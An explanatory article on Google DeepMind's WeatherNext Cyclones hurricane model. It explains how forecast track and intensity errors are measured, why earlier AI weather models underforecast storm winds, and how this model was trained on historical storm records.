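# WeatherNext Cyclones, Google DeepMind's award-winning hurricane forecasting model

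## The award and what a hurricane forecast contains

WeatherNext Cyclones is an artificial-intelligence model that forecasts tropical cyclones, the rotating storms called hurricanes in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific and typhoons in the western Pacific. Google DeepMind developed it with Google Research. Starting from the state of the whole atmosphere at one moment, the model predicts up to 15 days ahead where a storm will go, how strong its winds will become and how far they will reach. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) used its output in 2025, its first live season. On 6 August 2026 the developers published a study of the model in the journal *Nature* and released its code.

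Over the past 50 years, tropical cyclones have killed more than 700,000 people and caused $1.4 trillion in economic losses, according to *WeatherNext* (2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the study. Nobody can stop a cyclone, so defence depends mostly on knowing early where it will go and how severe it will be.

### The award

On 28 September 2026, the technology and science news site Gizmodo named Google DeepMind a winner of its fourth annual Science Fair awards for creating the model. In *The Winners of the 2026 Gizmodo Science Fair*, Dvorsky (2026) wrote that the site would announce ten winners, one each weekday until 2 October.

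Gizmodo does not appear to have published a selection method. Its announcements for 2023, 2024 and 2026 do not mention a jury, nominations or scores, and the credits suggest that its newsroom chose the winners. Gizmodo (2023) listed one editor and five reporters, and Gizmodo (2024) again listed editors and reporters but no outside panel. In 2023 the site praised its winners for "real results that aren't just hype and promises". They included NASA's DART team, which had already shifted an asteroid's orbit, but also SpinLaunch, a company still seeking to build its satellite launcher. So the prize is not much evidence that a weather model works. Gizmodo's reasons for giving it are more useful, because anyone can check most of them against forecasts and storm records.

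Lapointe (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Hurricane Forecast Model Provides a Whole Extra Day of Warning*, posed the question behind the award: can one AI model accurately forecast both a cyclone's track, meaning the path of its centre, and its intensity, meaning the strength of its wind? Weather models had long struggled to do both at once. The case that this one succeeded, and deserved a prize for it, comes down to six claims:

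- The model gives forecasters, on average, an extra day of predictive accuracy, which its developers equate with about a decade of progress in hurricane forecasting.
- It allowed the NHC to predict Hurricane Melissa's sudden strengthening and its landfall in Jamaica in October 2025, with about 80% confidence five days ahead and nearly 100% three days ahead.
- It reaches state-of-the-art accuracy on track, intensity and wind structure in a single model.
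- It generates up to 1,000 scenarios for a storm, and so better captures "gray swans", extremes that are physically plausible but so rare that the training data contain few examples.
- Its code is open to everyone.
- Communities that have lacked the resources and infrastructure for traditional forecasting can use it. Google DeepMind's supporting figure is that one 15-day forecast takes less than a minute on a TPU, a chip that Google designs for AI.

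Statisticians can test an average gain over many storms, but Melissa was one storm, and a single good forecast could be luck. The point about poorer communities is partly a prediction about what people will do with free software. Lapointe also relied heavily on the company's own chart and on interviews with Tom Andersson and Ferran Alet, who work at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the *Nature* study. NHC staff co-wrote the study too, which added expertise but did not provide an independent assessment.

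### One invented storm

Suppose a storm named Marlow is over open ocean at noon Universal Time on a Monday, 750 nautical miles (about 1,390 km) south-east of a populated island. The NHC issues a new forecast for such a storm every six hours. Each forecast contains the position of the storm's centre and its maximum wind at 12, 24, 36, 48, 60, 72, 96 and 120 hours after the starting time. The number of hours after the starting time is the lead time, and the line through the positions is the forecast track.

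A storm's intensity is its highest one-minute average wind speed at a height of 10 metres, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Glossary of NHC Terms*. Marlow's intensity on Monday is 45 knots. (A knot is one nautical mile per hour, about 1.15 mph or 1.85 km/h.) In a well-developed hurricane, the strongest wind is generally at the inner edge of the eyewall, the ring of storm cloud around the calm eye, so this single number describes only a small part of the storm.

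It also determines how the storm is classified. Marlow is a tropical storm at 45 knots and would become a hurricane at 64. The National Hurricane Center's *Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale* sorts hurricanes into five categories by wind speed alone.

| Class | Maximum wind (knots) | Maximum wind (mph) | Typical wind damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical depression | up to 33 | up to 38 | Below the scale |
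| Tropical storm | 34–63 | 39–73 | Below the scale |
| Category 1 | 64–82 | 74–95 | Damaged roofs and gutters; power cuts of up to several days |
| Category 2 | 83–95 | 96–110 | Major roof damage; near-total power loss for days to weeks |
| Category 3 | 96–112 | 111–129 | Roof decking torn off; no electricity or water for days to weeks |
| Category 4 | 113–136 | 130–156 | Most of the roof structure or some outer walls lost |
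| Category 5 | 137 or more | 157 or more | A high percentage of framed homes destroyed |

The scale does not account for flooding from rain or for storm surge, the seawater that a storm pushes ashore. A Category 1 hurricane can therefore cause deadly floods even where houses withstand its wind.

Now compare Monday's forecast for Marlow with what the storm went on to do.

| Lead time | Forecast wind | Actual wind | Intensity error | Track error |
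|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (Tuesday) | 55 knots | 60 knots | 5 knots | 30 nautical miles |
| 48 hours (Wednesday) | 70 knots | 95 knots | 25 knots | 55 nautical miles |
| 72 hours (Thursday) | 85 knots | 100 knots | 15 knots | 80 nautical miles |

The actual figures come from the best track, the record of a storm's position, strength and size that analysts draw up afterwards from all the available data. Track error is the distance over the Earth's surface between the forecast position and the best-track position. Intensity error is the gap between the two wind speeds, whichever is higher, so a forecast 25 knots too weak scores the same as one 25 knots too strong. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*, used these definitions to grade the center's own forecasts and the models for 2025. (Cangialosi and Martinez are also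 co-authors of the *Nature* study.)

Between Tuesday and Wednesday Marlow's wind rose by 35 knots. Forecasters call a rise of at least 30 knots in 24 hours rapid intensification. Monday's forecast missed it, predicting a rise of only 15 knots for the same day. An islander who read that forecast would have expected a Category 1 hurricane by Wednesday, but Marlow was at the very top of Category 2. The track forecast was decent. A forecast can easily be good on track and poor on intensity, or the reverse, which is why Gizmodo's question covers both.

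Neither number measures how wide the storm is. Forecasters describe its width with wind radii, which are the distances that winds of at least 34, 50 and 64 knots reach from the centre in each of four quadrants. If Marlow's 34-knot winds reach 130 nautical miles to the north-east but only 70 to the south-west, a town 100 nautical miles north-east of the centre is within them, but a town the same distance to the south-west is not. Storms are normally lopsided like this. The National Hurricane Center's rule of thumb is that hurricane-force winds reach about 75 nautical miles to the right of the centre, looking along the storm's path, and 50 to the left. The best track is less certain for wind radii than for position or maximum wind, so a model's score on wind radii is less certain too.

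One storm proves little about a model, so evaluators average the errors over a season or several. Seasons differ in difficulty, though, and a low average may only mean that the year's storms behaved themselves. To allow for this, Cangialosi and colleagues also calculated skill, the percentage by which a forecast improves on a crude baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

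For track, the baseline is CLIPER5, a simple statistical model that extrapolates from the storm's recent behaviour and the typical behaviour of past storms, without data on the current atmosphere. If CLIPER5 had missed Marlow's Wednesday position by 220 nautical miles, the official forecast, which missed by 55, would have a skill of 75%. The NHC's real Atlantic track forecasts in 2025 had a skill of 52% at 12 hours and 72% at 48 and 60 hours.

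All of this treats a forecast as a single best guess, but the islanders also need to know how much to trust it. The National Hurricane Center's public maps show a cone around the forecast track. The cone encloses a series of circles, each large enough to have contained two-thirds of the official track errors at that lead time over the previous five years. Because its width is based on past storms, the cone is no wider for an erratic storm than for a steady one.

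An ensemble is a set of differing forecasts from the same starting time, used to estimate the uncertainty in the forecast for a particular storm. Each forecast is called a member, and in 2025 WeatherNext Cyclones produced 50 at a time. If 40 of the 50 members take Marlow across the island, the ensemble gives an 80% probability of a hit. The model's probabilities are wrong if, over many occasions when it gives 80%, the storm hits much more or much less often than 80% of the time, so a single miss would not prove the forecast wrong.

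Forecasters often use the ensemble mean, the average of the members, as a single best guess. It tends to have a low error, but it can hide the outcome that matters most. Suppose 40 members give Marlow a wind of 70 knots on Wednesday and the other 10 give it 130. The mean is 82 knots, a Category 1 hurricane. No member predicted 82 knots, and the mean doesn't show the one-in-five chance of a Category 4.

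### What an extra day means

Google DeepMind's main claim is that the model's three-day forecasts are as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. Suppose an older model misses a storm's centre by an average of 65 nautical miles at two days and 95 at three. A model with a one-day gain would miss by 65 at three days, reducing the three-day error by nearly a third. Marlow will reach the island around noon on Thursday, so the islanders would have a forecast that accurate on Monday with the newer model, instead of Tuesday with the older one.

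How much a one-day gain reduces forecast error depends on how fast errors grow with lead time. The NHC's average Atlantic track error in 2025 rose from 20 nautical miles at 12 hours to 162 at 120 hours, or a little over 30 per day, so a one-day gain would reduce the error by about that much. The reduction would be smaller where errors grow more slowly, and if intensity errors hardly differ between day three and day four, a one-day gain there may reduce the error by only a knot or two. The gain is also an average, so the forecast for a particular storm may not improve by a full day.

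Gizmodo's headline refers to an extra day of "warning", which is a stronger claim than an extra day of accuracy. The NHC issues a hurricane watch 48 hours before it expects tropical-storm-force winds to begin, and a hurricane warning 36 hours before. A better model does not change that schedule, but it can help forecasters put the warning on the right stretch of coast. It can also give officials reason to act on a four-day forecast when they would once have waited.

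### Who makes the models and who warns the public

Public weather agencies build most of the models that hurricane forecasters consult. The US National Weather Service runs the Global Forecast System, and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an intergovernmental body, runs an ensemble called ENS. Britain's Met Office has a global model with grid points roughly 16 by 10 km apart at the equator, according to its *Tropical cyclone verification northern hemisphere 2025*. These models calculate the weather from physical equations. Google DeepMind, a private company new to this group, trained its model on past weather instead.

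Official forecasts come from a small number of centres, each responsible for part of the ocean. The NHC in Miami covers the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific as far as 140 degrees west, and the Central Pacific Hurricane Center in Honolulu covers the area from there to the International Date Line. The Japan Meteorological Agency's centre in Tokyo covers the western Pacific, where the US military's Joint Typhoon Warning Center in Hawaii also issues forecasts. National weather services warn people in their own countries. Google DeepMind does not issue official warnings, and in its announcement it refers readers to their local meteorological agency for them.

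The NHC releases each forecast three hours after its nominal starting time. In those three hours, a forecaster has to choose one position and one wind speed for each lead time, based on the output of many models that may well disagree.

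## Forecasting a storm's path and strength before 2025

Until 2025, NHC forecasters mostly used different models to predict a storm's track and its wind speed. Global models such as the Global Forecast System predicted tracks well, but the best guidance on wind speed came from statistical formulas and from regional models that cover only the area around a storm. This split was due partly to how cyclones work and partly to limits on computing power.

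### Steering winds and the storm's core

A cyclone moves with the air around it. The National Hurricane Center compares it to a cork in a stream, and a presentation by the center describes track forecasting as "a relatively simple problem with well-understood physics". The winds that steer a cyclone belong to weather systems hundreds or thousands of kilometres across, which are large enough for satellites and weather balloons to measure well. A global model can represent the storm itself quite badly and still forecast its track correctly, as long as the surrounding winds are right.

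Intensity depends on much smaller processes. The storm takes heat and moisture from the sea, and thunderstorms near the centre release that heat and drive the wind. The wind can strengthen or weaken over the next day depending on how completely the thunderstorms encircle the eye, or whether dry air gets into the core. In a typical storm, the strongest wind is only about 40 km from the centre.

A better track forecast sometimes improves the intensity forecast too. A storm's maximum wind typically falls by about half in the 12 hours after it moves inland, so a forecast that puts the storm on the wrong side of a coastline will also be badly wrong about its strength. But Cangialosi, Blake and colleagues (2020), in *Recent Progress in Tropical Cyclone Intensity Forecasting at the National Hurricane Center*, found that the correlation between track errors and intensity errors in the center's Atlantic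 forecasts from 2010 to 2019 was below 0.2 at every lead time. Better forecasts of the steering winds would therefore not have fixed most of the intensity problem.

### What a finer grid costs

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into cells and calculates the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in each one at short time steps. It blurs anything smaller than a few cells. The Global Forecast System has cells about 13 km wide, but Ramstrom, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2023), who worked on the US hurricane model, wrote that simulating a storm's core requires cells 1 to 4 km wide. They judged that no one could run a global model with cells that small in the time forecasters have.

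Halving the distance between a weather model's grid points quadruples the number of points across the map and requires time steps about half as long, so the computation increases roughly eightfold. Going from 9 km to 2 km makes the grid 4.5 times finer and requires about 90 times as much computation (4.5 cubed), even with no extra vertical layers. A weather agency that wants more detail from the same computer has to accept a smaller area or fewer ensemble members.

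The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) used its computing power to run many forecasts over the whole globe. Its ensemble, ENS, has 50 members, each with grid points about 9 km apart. Alet, Andersson and colleagues note in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, the *Nature* study of WeatherNext Cyclones, that the spacing was twice as wide until 27 June 2023.

On the same day, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the NHC's parent agency, brought a model with the opposite priorities into service, according to HFIP's *HAFS Enters Operations*. The Hurricane Analysis and Forecast System (HAFS) covers a region roughly 80 degrees across, centred on one storm, with grid points 6 km apart. A smaller grid inside that region, called the nest, has points 2 km apart and moves with the storm. HAFS has about 20 grid points between the storm's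 centre and a ring of strongest wind 40 km away, compared with four in ENS.

HAFS makes a single forecast of each storm, though, and every additional storm needs its own run. In a planning document, NOAA allotted about 6,000 processor cores per storm, or 42,000 for seven storms at once. At that rate, an ensemble of 50 forecasts for one storm would take 300,000 cores. NOAA has since refined the grid a little. In 2024, the main version had a grid spacing of 5.4 km, with a 1.8 km nest, according to HAFS's *Technical Overview*.

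Before AI models, a forecaster could have many coarse forecasts of a storm or a single detailed forecast. The coarse ensemble gave a fair idea of the uncertainty in the storm's track but could not represent its core well. HAFS, the detailed model, could represent the core, but a single run gives no probability that a storm will suddenly strengthen.

### Steady gains in track, four flat decades in intensity

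The center's forecasters began issuing 24-hour position forecasts in 1954, and track accuracy has improved more or less steadily since the 1960s. By the 2010s, a five-day track forecast was about as accurate as a 36-hour forecast had been in the 1970s (DeMaria, 2020, *The Impact of Tropical Cyclone Research on Operational Forecasting*). Cangialosi and colleagues estimated that average Atlantic track error had fallen by about two-thirds since the 1970s. They thought it reasonable to call this one of the greatest advances in Earth science of the past half century.

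Forecasts improved mainly because global models did, with faster computers, more observations and better ways of combining those observations into a starting state. Alet and colleagues cite a gain of about one day of lead time per decade, which is the basis for Google DeepMind's "decade of progress" comparison.

All of this did almost nothing to improve intensity forecasts between 1970 and 2010. In the early 1990s forecasters relied mainly on SHIFOR, the intensity counterpart of the CLIPER5 formula for track. The center also graded its forecasts against SHIFOR. In the 1990s the official intensity forecasts beat a version of that baseline by only 9%.

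In the mid-1990s forecasters got two new tools. SHIPS, a statistical model, estimates the change in a storm's wind from the surrounding weather, the ocean and satellite images. The GFDL hurricane model was the first at the center to calculate the wind from physical equations. SHIPS had a lower two-day error than the GFDL model in ten of the eleven years from 1996 to 2006, and the GFDL model did worse on average than the crude baseline.

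That began to change after 2008, when NOAA set up the Hurricane Forecast Improvement Project, which Congress funded from the following year. The project aimed to cut average intensity errors by 20% within five years and by 50% within ten. Much of the effort went into HWRF, a regional model and forerunner of HAFS. The center had started using HWRF in 2007, with unimpressive results at first. By 2013 it was the most accurate single model for predicting Atlantic intensity two days ahead, and it held that position every year from 2015 to 2019.

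Cangialosi and colleagues calculated the center's average Atlantic intensity errors by decade, in knots:

| Lead time | 1990–99 | 2000–09 | 2010–19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 9.8 | 10.1 | 8.5 |
| 48 hours | 15.3 | 14.7 | 12.0 |
| 72 hours | 18.8 | 18.3 | 13.8 |
| 120 hours | No forecasts | 21.0 | 15.2 |

The five-day error fell by 28% in the last of these decades, well short of 50% but real progress after such a long plateau. The paper expresses little doubt that the project contributed. Better statistical models and track forecasts probably helped too, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

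The averages also include many storms whose strength hardly changed. The storms that matter most are those that strengthen suddenly. Errors for this rapid intensification were still about two to three times larger than for other cases, according to *A potential explanation for the global increase in tropical cyclone rapid intensification*.

### Hurricane Otis, October 2023

On the night of Monday 23 October 2023, Otis was a tropical storm about 265 miles (425 km) from Acapulco, on Mexico's Pacific coast. In the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Otis Advisory Number 7* (2023), forecasters estimated its wind at 50 mph (about 45 knots) and expected it to be near hurricane strength at landfall. Six hours later, in *Tropical Storm Otis Discussion Number 8* (2023), they raised the forecast, predicting a Category 1 hurricane with a wind of 75 knots at 06:00 Universal Time on Wednesday.

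Otis came ashore near Acapulco at about 06:25 that day. Brown (2023), in *Hurricane Otis Discussion Number 13*, estimated its wind at 145 knots (Category 5). The forecast issued less than a day earlier was 70 knots too low.

| Hours before landfall | Estimated wind at the time (knots) | Strongest wind forecast (knots) |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 45 | About 60 |
| 21 | 55 | 75 |
| 15 | 60 | 80 |
| 2 | About 145 | Category 5 at landfall |

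Tuesday morning's forecast got Otis's path roughly right, with the centre crossing the same part of the coast a few hours later than it did. The intensity forecast failed, as it did for the invented storm Marlow, but Otis's wind rose by 90 knots in a day, compared with Marlow's 35.

The forecasters' 75 knots was at the high end of the guidance, partly because a statistical index gave about a one-in-four chance of rapid intensification, a rise of at least 30 knots. In the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Otis Discussion Number 9* (2023), they again forecast a stronger storm than most models did and warned that they might have to raise the forecast further. They had noticed the risk, but no model gave them grounds to forecast a rise of 90 knots.

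On Tuesday morning, none of the most reliable models had Otis even becoming a hurricane, according to The Eyewall's *Trying to make sense of why Otis exploded en route to Acapulco*. The center's own discussion suggests that some models did slightly better, because it describes the 75-knot forecast as closest to HWRF and to HAFS-B, one of the two versions of HAFS. Even these specialised models with fine grids appear to have predicted only about half of the wind speed that arrived. All the global models missed the intensification, according to *Dynamic Forcing Behind Rapid Intensification of Hurricane Lidia* (2025).

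Besides a fine grid, a model needs an accurate picture of the storm's core to start from, and for Otis that picture was poor. Early on Tuesday the forecasters had no recent microwave images of the storm's inner structure, and no aircraft was due to reach it until the afternoon. In FOX Weather's *How did Hurricane Otis' record intensification catch advanced forecast models by surprise?*, Lt. Col. Kaitlyn McLaughlin said the aircraft's crew expected a tropical storm and found at least a Category 2 hurricane. The National Hurricane Center then raised its forecast to Category 4 late on Tuesday. At 04:00 Universal Time, less than two and a half hours before landfall, its *Hurricane Otis Tropical Cyclone Update* (2023) reported that Otis was a Category 5 and still strengthening.

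Otis killed at least 52 people. The destructive potential of wind rises with the cube of its speed, so the Royal Meteorological Society's *Otis teaches a terrifying lesson in rapid hurricane intensification* puts the storm's at 13 times what Monday night's forecast of 70 mph implied. "We were expecting a hurricane," NHC director Mike Brennan said in Axios' *How Hurricane Otis shocked forecasters in a "nightmare scenario"* (2023), but a Category 4 or 5 was very different.

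Otis remains hard to forecast. In *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions for tropical cyclone intensity* (2026), researchers gave neural networks the text of the center's discussions and data on the storm. Starting from the same Tuesday morning, one network predicted that the winds would strengthen by 24 knots.

### The first AI weather models

By the time Otis formed, several AI models were already forecasting the global weather without physical equations. NVIDIA released FourCastNet in 2022, and Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast followed. Google DeepMind's next model, GenCast, produced an ensemble of forecasts rather than a single one like GraphCast's.

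These models learned from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. ECMWF combined decades of observations with one fixed version of its weather model to produce a complete picture of the atmosphere for every hour since 1959. During training, GraphCast received the state of the atmosphere at two successive moments and predicted the state six hours later. Training then adjusted its internal settings to reduce the difference from ERA5. For a ten-day forecast, GraphCast makes 40 of these six-hour predictions in sequence, using each prediction as input for the next.

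Training takes a lot of computing, but running the finished model takes very little. On a mid-range server with one graphics processor, FourCastNet could produce a ten-day global forecast in about a minute, so large ensembles no longer seemed to require much computing. However, the grid points in these models were a quarter of a degree apart, or about 28 km at the equator, which was coarser than the ENS grid.

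AI weather models forecast storm tracks well from early on. In GraphCast's original tests on storms from 2018 to 2021, its median track error at five days was about 10% lower than that of ECMWF's main single forecast. But developers had used different methods and different storms in their tests, so the results were hard to compare with those of the models forecasters already used.

DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts*, ran a fairer comparison. They took GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and two versions of FourCastNet, started all of them from the US global analysis, and graded their forecasts by the NHC's own procedure. The test covered every northern-hemisphere storm that the US centres had monitored from May to November 2023, more than 1,200 forecasts in all, and none of the models had seen that year in training. (DeMaria, Franklin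 and Kate Musgrave later co-wrote the *Nature* study as well.)

The researchers used a program called a tracker to find a storm in each model's output. It follows the rotating wind about 1.5 km above the surface, then looks for the highest surface wind within 300 km of the centre. They threw out three forecasts, all from the first FourCastNet, in which the wind exceeded 500 knots.

All the models except the first FourCastNet predicted storm tracks about as accurately as ECMWF's model. GraphCast was the best from day four onward, with errors up to 13% smaller than ECMWF's, although the difference was not statistically significant.

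The researchers then repeated the test under the conditions forecasters face. The newest run of a global model usually arrives after the NHC's three-hour deadline. AI models usually miss it too, because they have to wait for an analysis to start from. Forecasters therefore take the run from six hours earlier and shift it to match the storm's latest position and wind. With this adjustment, GraphCast's errors in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were 15% smaller than those of the best conventional model at four days and 28% smaller at five.

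The models forecast intensity poorly. Without an adjustment to match the storm's current wind, their average error climbed to about 40 knots after three days and stayed there. An error that large could mean forecasting a 60-knot tropical storm instead of a 100-knot Category 3 hurricane. Nearly every forecast was too low, because the average bias, in which high and low errors cancel out, was almost as large as the average error. The adjustment helped, but all four models still did worse than the simple statistical baseline. These results support what Ferran Alet told Lapointe, that AI was then "even worse than physics-based models" at intensity.

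DeMaria and colleagues also tested whether the AI forecasts would improve a consensus, the average of several models that forecasters often start from. Adding all four to the track consensus reduced its five-day error by 11%. The center's five-day track forecasts had been improving by about 2% a year, so the reduction equaled more than five years of progress. Adding all four to the intensity consensus made it less accurate at every lead time.

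One season is a small sample, and the AI models might have performed better if they had started from ECMWF's analyses instead of the US analysis. Neither limitation could plausibly explain a bias of 40 knots.

Forecasts of Otis fit the same pattern. *Kunyu* (2023), a paper by the developers of another early AI model, compared forecasts from several such models and ECMWF's, starting from 21 October, four days before landfall. None of them captured the intensification. The developers' own model did best, but it predicted only a tropical storm.

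### Why the forecast winds were too low

Part of the bias was already in the training data. An analysis has one wind value for each grid cell, which is closer to the cell's average wind than to its highest. ERA5's grid points are 31 km apart, so a narrow ring of violent wind 40 km from the storm's centre gets averaged with the calmer air on either side. If the real peak is 100 knots and the strongest cell holds 70, the tracker would report 70 even for a model that reproduced the analysis perfectly. ECMWF's physics-based forecasts used a finer grid but still started about 20 knots too low.

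This can't be the whole explanation, because it would produce a roughly constant bias that forecasters could simply correct. The AI models' bias overtook ECMWF's within 12 hours and kept growing for about three days. DeMaria and colleagues suspected that the cause was how the models were trained. They were trained to minimise average error over the whole map, which can favour predicting a weak storm over a strong one in slightly the wrong place.

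For example, suppose a storm is equally likely to be in either of two neighbouring cells, and the wind will be 100 knots in the cell with the storm and 20 knots in the other. A model that picks one cell will be exactly right half the time. The other half, it will be off by 80 knots in both cells, for a total squared error of 80² + 80² = 12,800, so its average is 6,400. A model that predicts 60 knots in both cells will always be off by 40 knots in each, for a total of 40² + 40² = 3,200. The second model has half the average error of the first, but its forecast shows tropical-storm wind in both cells instead of a hurricane in one.

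To see how far this effect could go, the researchers built an idealised storm in which the wind V at a distance r from the centre is

V = Vm × (r / rm) for r up to rm

V = Vm × (rm / r)^0.5 for r beyond rm

Here Vm is the maximum wind speed and rm is its distance from the storm's center. They began with 53.3 knots at 40 km. They moved the storm by 15 km to imitate the models' typical track error over six hours, then found the Vm and rm that would give the lowest squared error against the storm in its original position. They repeated this step 28 times, enough for a seven-day forecast. The storm weakened and spread out, and by day five rm had roughly doubled.

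The idealised storm weakened more slowly than the storms in the AI forecasts, especially in the first 12 hours, but its wind ended up at a similar speed. The researchers concluded that coarse training data and the averaging effect probably both weakened the forecast storms early on. This toy model does not prove that the real networks learned to weaken storms for this reason, but its results match their behaviour. In August 2023, for example, Hurricane Dora held a steady 115 knots for a day, while in Pangu-Weather's forecast its inner winds dropped and its ring of strongest wind widened.

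The four AI models also posed a problem for ensemble forecasting. Their intensity forecasts differed from one another by less than half as much as those of four conventional models. A forecaster who took this agreement as a reason for confidence would have been badly misled, because all four models' forecasts were too low.

One remedy is to correct the predicted wind after the model has run. A storm's maximum wind is closely related to the air pressure at its centre, so to compare their new model fairly with GenCast, Alet and colleagues estimated GenCast's winds from its pressures instead of reading them off the grid. This significantly reduced both the error and the bias. Later corrections reduced the error much more. In cases of rapid intensification, the correction in *AIFS-TC* (2026) cut the average error of ECMWF's own AI model from 71.1 knots to 20.9, about level with the NHC's official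 forecasts at 20.1.

The other remedy is to change the training by using different data or a different measure of error. Google DeepMind did this for WeatherNext Cyclones by adding historical records of storms to the training data.

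## How the model learned from past storms

WeatherNext Cyclones is a global weather model with extra outputs for storms. It forecasts the weather in much the same way as GraphCast and GenCast. The developers also trained the network on storm records, so it predicts a storm's maximum wind directly, and users don't have to read it off a coarse wind map.

### One six-hour step

The network starts from two successive analyses, six hours apart. Each analysis is an estimate of the state of the whole atmosphere on a grid of 721 rows of 1,440 points, or just over a million points, spaced a quarter of a degree (about 28 km) apart. According to Alet and colleagues, the network receives six values for each point at each of 13 levels, from near the ground to a height of about 20 km: the temperature, the humidity, the height of the pressure level, the vertical motion of the air and the two horizontal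 components of the wind. Five more values cover the surface: air temperature, two wind components, sea-level pressure and sea temperature. The total is 83 values per point, or about 86 million per analysis. The network also receives the terrain, a map of land and sea, each point's latitude and longitude, the time of day and the time of year.

According to kashif's *WeatherNext Cyclones*, the documentation for an outside programmer's conversion of the released model, the network first moves all this information onto a mesh of 40,962 points. Neighbouring points are roughly 120 km apart and cover the globe almost evenly, whereas a latitude–longitude grid crowds its points together near the poles. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, then updates the mesh in 24 layers. In each layer, a point can draw on information from points up to 32 steps away, or nearly 4,000 km. Finally,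 the network moves the result back to the grid as the predicted weather six hours later.

Like GraphCast, the model then uses its prediction as input for the next step, and sixty steps make a 15-day forecast. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, a preprint on a weather-only version of the model, write this as a chain of probabilities. If X₀ is the latest analysis, X₋₁ the one before it and X₁ to X₆₀ the predicted weather, then

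p(X₁, …, X₆₀ | X₀, X₋₁) = p(X₁ | X₀, X₋₁) × p(X₂ | X₁, X₀) × … × p(X₆₀ | X₅₉, X₅₈)

Each factor is the probability of the next map given the two before it. The equation uses probabilities because the same two maps can lead to different weather. Random numbers fed into the network at each step make the ensemble members differ.

New forecasts start every six hours from ECMWF's latest analysis. Google lists the same grid, time step and starting data for WeatherNext 2, a later update of the model.

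### The training data

The developers used three collections of data, which Google DeepMind puts at nearly 20 terabytes of weather and nearly 5,000 storms.

| Data | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|
| ERA5 | Global weather every six hours, January 1979 to January 2018 | Most of the training |
| ECMWF's operational analyses (HRES-fc0) | Global weather every six hours, from 2016 | Last stage of training; starting point of live forecasts |
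| IBTrACS | Position, strength and size of past cyclones | Later stages of training, for the storm outputs |

ERA5 is long and consistent, but it isn't available in time for live forecasts, which start from ECMWF's operational analyses instead. These cover fewer years, and ECMWF has changed its model several times over that period. They also use only observations from within three hours of the time they describe, while ERA5 uses 12-hour windows. Training on the operational analyses last adapts the network to the kind of data it will receive in live use.

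IBTrACS gathers records from agencies that define wind speed differently. Some average it over ten minutes, for example, rather than one. The developers used the values from two US agencies, the NHC and the Joint Typhoon Warning Center, which both average over one minute. They also used winds recorded by agencies in China, India, Réunion and Australia. For each agency, they fitted a straight line to convert its winds to the US equivalent, based on storms that it and a US agency had both assessed between 1979 and 2015. They averaged the converted values to make a second wind target for training, but did not score the model's predictions of it.

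Storm records are better in some oceans than in others. In the *Peer Review File*, which *Nature* published with the study, a referee asked whether patterns learned from the well-observed Atlantic could mislead the model in the Indian Ocean. The developers called this a valid concern but replied that the weather data are equally good everywhere and that the model had improved on earlier models in every ocean in 2023 and 2024. That is only a partial answer, because a bias in one ocean's storm records would affect the test data as well as the training data.

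The least reliable records are of the distance from a storm's centre to its strongest wind. Another referee pointed out that the NHC did not begin checking this figure after each season until 2021, and most of the training years are earlier. The developers still trained the model to predict this distance, but left it out of the published scores.

Training took about 575,000 steps. At least the first 500,000 used ERA5 alone, starting on a coarser one-degree grid. The developers then added an output layer for storms, trained only that layer for 5,000 steps, and finally trained the whole network together.

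In the last stage, the network was also trained to forecast from its own predictions, up to eight steps, or two days, ahead (in a reply to a referee, the developers said three days). The developers then measured its error, giving every step equal weight. They thought this helped the model at lead times longer than those it had trained on, which make up most of a 15-day forecast.

### Turning storm records into maps

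A best track is a table, but the network works with maps, so the developers had to draw each row onto the grid. One row for Marlow, the invented storm, would give the time (Monday noon), a latitude and longitude, a wind of 45 knots, a central pressure and a set of wind radii. The developers gave each kind of information its own map, or channel.

The first channel shows whether a storm exists. It is zero over almost the whole globe and rises smoothly to 1 at a storm's centre, in the bell shape of a Gaussian curve. Because the peak is smooth, the error grows with the distance between the predicted and actual centres. With the simpler method of putting a 1 in the grid cell that contains the centre and a 0 in every other cell, a prediction one cell off would score as badly as one on the wrong side of the ocean. The smooth peak can also mark a position between grid points. For example, if two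 neighbouring points have equal values, the centre is midway between them.

The other channels hold the storm's properties. kashif counts 16 channels: existence, maximum wind, central pressure, the distance to the strongest wind, and twelve wind radii (three wind speeds in each of four quadrants). The property channels have values only near a storm's centre. Everywhere else they are blank rather than zero, so training ignores those cells. A value of 100 in the wind channel therefore means that a storm centred in that cell would have a maximum wind of 100 knots.

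Suppose there is a 40% chance that Marlow will still exist on Saturday, and that if it does, its wind will be 100 knots. If the wind channel contained zeros wherever there was no storm, the average would be 40 knots, the strength of a weak tropical storm, which occurs in neither case. Because the channel is left blank in those places instead, the model can give 0.4 for existence and 100 knots for wind.

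Separate channels for wind and existence also help when the storm's position is uncertain. When a 100-knot storm was equally likely to be in either of two neighbouring cells, training rewarded earlier AI models for predicting 60 knots in both. This model can predict 100 knots in both cells in its wind channel and represent the uncertainty about position in its existence channel.

In their replies to the referees, the developers argued that GenCast's method would have made this harder. GenCast builds a forecast by gradually cleaning up a noisy version of the map it is trying to predict, so during training that map is also part of the input. A network can't take blank cells as input, and filling them with a placeholder value would have revealed the storm's location.

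The property channels extend about 120 km from a storm's centre, an area that covers some 60 grid points in the tropics. The developers chose a distance large enough to include several grid points but small enough that two storms would not overlap, since no two in the historical record had come within 240 km of each other. A referee called the choice central to many of the results and asked the developers to test other values. They didn't, because each value would have required expensive retraining.

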